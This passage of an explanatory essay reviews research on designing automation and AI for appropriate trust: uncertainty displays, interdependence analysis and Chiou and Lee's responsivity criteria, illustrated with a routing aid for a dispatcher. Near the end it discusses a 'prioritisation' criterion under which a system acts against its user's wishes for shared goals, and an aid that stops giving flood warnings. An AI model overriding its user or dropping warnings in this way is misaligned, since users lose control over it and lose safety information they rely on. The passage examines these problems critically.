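Careful testing would prevent many of the honest mistakes. Wall and colleagues advise designers to consider how somebody could misread or misuse each feature. Such precautions wouldn't stop a company willing to mislead people, so buyers also need outside checks of its accuracy figures. A large customer could insist on trying rival products on its own tasks before buying one. The paper is useful for knowing what to look for, but less so for judging how suspicious to be, because it doesn't measure how often companies mislead users in these ways.

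### What to show, but not how

A designer who decides to show uncertainty must also choose how to show it, and people may respond very differently to two honest displays of the same forecast. Wall and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which online participants rated the trustworthiness of various charts and predicted the trend in US deaths over the next two weeks.

People most trusted charts with a single forecast line or one shaded band showing a 95% confidence interval, but they made poor predictions with them. Relabelling the same band as 25%, 50% or 99% made surprisingly little difference to people's trust. Charts showing forecasts from six to nine different groups produced relatively high trust and good predictions, but adding more forecasts made the charts harder to use without improving decisions.

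The shaded band and the separate lines both follow the advice to show uncertainty. A designer with only that advice would have no reason to prefer the lines, and might well choose the band because it looks cleaner and users say they trust it.

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and machines work together, have made a more general complaint. They argue that knowing which factors affect trust gives designers too little detail to work with. Their alternative starts from interdependence, the ways in which a person and a machine need each other's help, or could benefit from it, in a shared task. Designers divide the task into steps. For each step they ask who can do it, who could help, and what each side would need to observe, predict or direct in the other's work. Applied to the dispatcher and her routing aid, part of the analysis might look like this:

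| Step | The aid | The dispatcher | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which roads are open | Has yesterday's reports | Can call drivers on the road | A list of the closures the aid used, and a way to add one |
| Estimate driving times | Calculates them reliably | Can only guess | A time for each route, without the calculation |
| Decide how urgent the load is | Has no information | Can ask the clinic | A question for her before planning starts |

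This is much closer to a specification than "show the process". It covers controls as well as displays, and it gives designers a reason to leave some information out. The closures and the driving-time calculation are both process information under Lee and See's definition, but only the closures are worth the dispatcher's attention, because she may know something that the aid doesn't.

Lee and See could fairly reply that they called their guidelines tentative and that any general list leaves work for the designer. The two approaches are also compatible, since a designer can use interdependence to decide which information about performance, process and purpose to show on the screen.

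But Johnson and Bradshaw's approach is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A company that sells a routing product can list the steps of planning a route, whereas the developer of a general assistant can't list the steps of every job people will give it. The analysis also depends on knowing which steps the machine does reliably, and those may change with the next update.

### Systems that respond to people

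Some researchers think that informing people, however skilfully, will not be enough. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that a system also has to respond to the person using it. John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 guidelines, had earlier helped Chiou develop this idea.

Chiou and Lee object to treating every case as supervisory control, in which one person oversees a highly capable machine. Researchers who study that arrangement mostly examine how well the person spots the machine's errors, and designers try to help by providing the right information at the right time. Chiou and Lee agree that people need information, but they argue that in complex work each side will always have information the other lacks, and that people have to make some difficult decisions whatever the display shows. Too much information can also wear people out, so that they hand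 over both the work and their sense of responsibility for it to the machine.

They therefore want designers to aim for responsivity, which they define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Suppose 20 of the routing aid's 100 recommendations are wrong, 12 of them because of road closures the dispatcher knows about. If the aid lists the closures it used for every trip, she has to read 100 lists to catch those 12 errors. A more responsive aid might ask her about a particular bridge only when its route depends on an old report. If that happens on 30 trips, including all 12, she can prevent the same errors by answering 30 short questions.

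Chiou and Lee propose five working criteria for judging how responsive a system is. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the dispatcher's aid.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The system has what it needs for the task, or gives timely notice that it doesn't | A warning before planning starts that the flood service is offline |
| Human-centred | It anticipates the person's needs and notices when she has missed something | A second alert after she overlooks a storm warning |
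| Collaboration | It is clear who does what, and the system takes the initiative when appropriate | An offer to replan the other trips while she calls the clinic |
| Contextualisation | It keeps track of changes in its surroundings and its own capabilities | A new route after a driver reports a landslide |
| Prioritisation | It puts shared goals ahead of one person's when they conflict | A slower route that keeps the main road clear for ambulances |

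Lee and See's 2004 guidelines aimed to match a person's trust to what the automation could do, which makes most sense when its abilities are fairly fixed. That aim needs revising if a system and its user keep adjusting to each other, because what they can achieve then depends partly on how well they work together. Designers need to support trust as a continuing process, in which people can influence the system as well as judge it. Besides counting how often people accept right and wrong advice, designers should look at whether the person and the system cooperate and recover from surprises.

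Responsivity also changes the point at which people learn about a system's limits. A company can follow Lee and See's advice to show a system's purpose by describing the intended uses in a manual. Chiou and Lee want the system to communicate a limit when it matters, and they criticise demonstrating a system in a few favourable cases and leaving the rest to the terms of use. Communicating limits during use suits general-purpose AI, since nobody can list all its limits beforehand. But a system can warn people only about the limits it detects, and language models' confidence scores still fail to flag many of their errors.

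Timing also matters, and Chiou and Lee point out that a fast answer can do harm if it interrupts someone at the wrong moment. The dispatcher would probably want to hear about a flooded road immediately, but not about a route that saves two minutes while she is on the phone to a stranded driver.

So far, the case for responsivity is based more on theory than on tests of working systems. Chiou and Lee's team began with 15 known problems in how people work with machines and grouped them into the five criteria. They then searched for published evidence, found 2,981 articles and selected 315 to review in full. They report substantial support for each criterion, but less for some of the points within the criteria. They plan to turn the criteria into a scoring scheme and test it with human participants. Until then, nobody can say whether people make better decisions with systems that score well.

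A responsive system could also gain undeserved trust. Wall and colleagues cite an experiment in which forecasters thought an algorithm performed better if they could adjust its forecasts. An assistant that adapts to its user might benefit from a similar effect, and it could adapt in the wrong direction. If the routing aid learns that the dispatcher dislikes interruptions, it may stop warning her about floods. She would also find it harder to learn from colleagues, because their aids would behave differently from hers.

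Prioritisation is also a problem because a system will sometimes act against the wishes of the person using it. Chiou and Lee's example of a shared goal is a military commander's, which may conflict with what an individual soldier wants. They suggest the system could show how certain it is that it is serving the shared goal. But the goals of a delivery company, its drivers and the clinic may all differ, and somebody has to decide which count as shared. The dispatcher can't judge how far to trust such an aid unless she knows whose goals it will put first. Lee and See asked designers to provide this kind of information about purpose.
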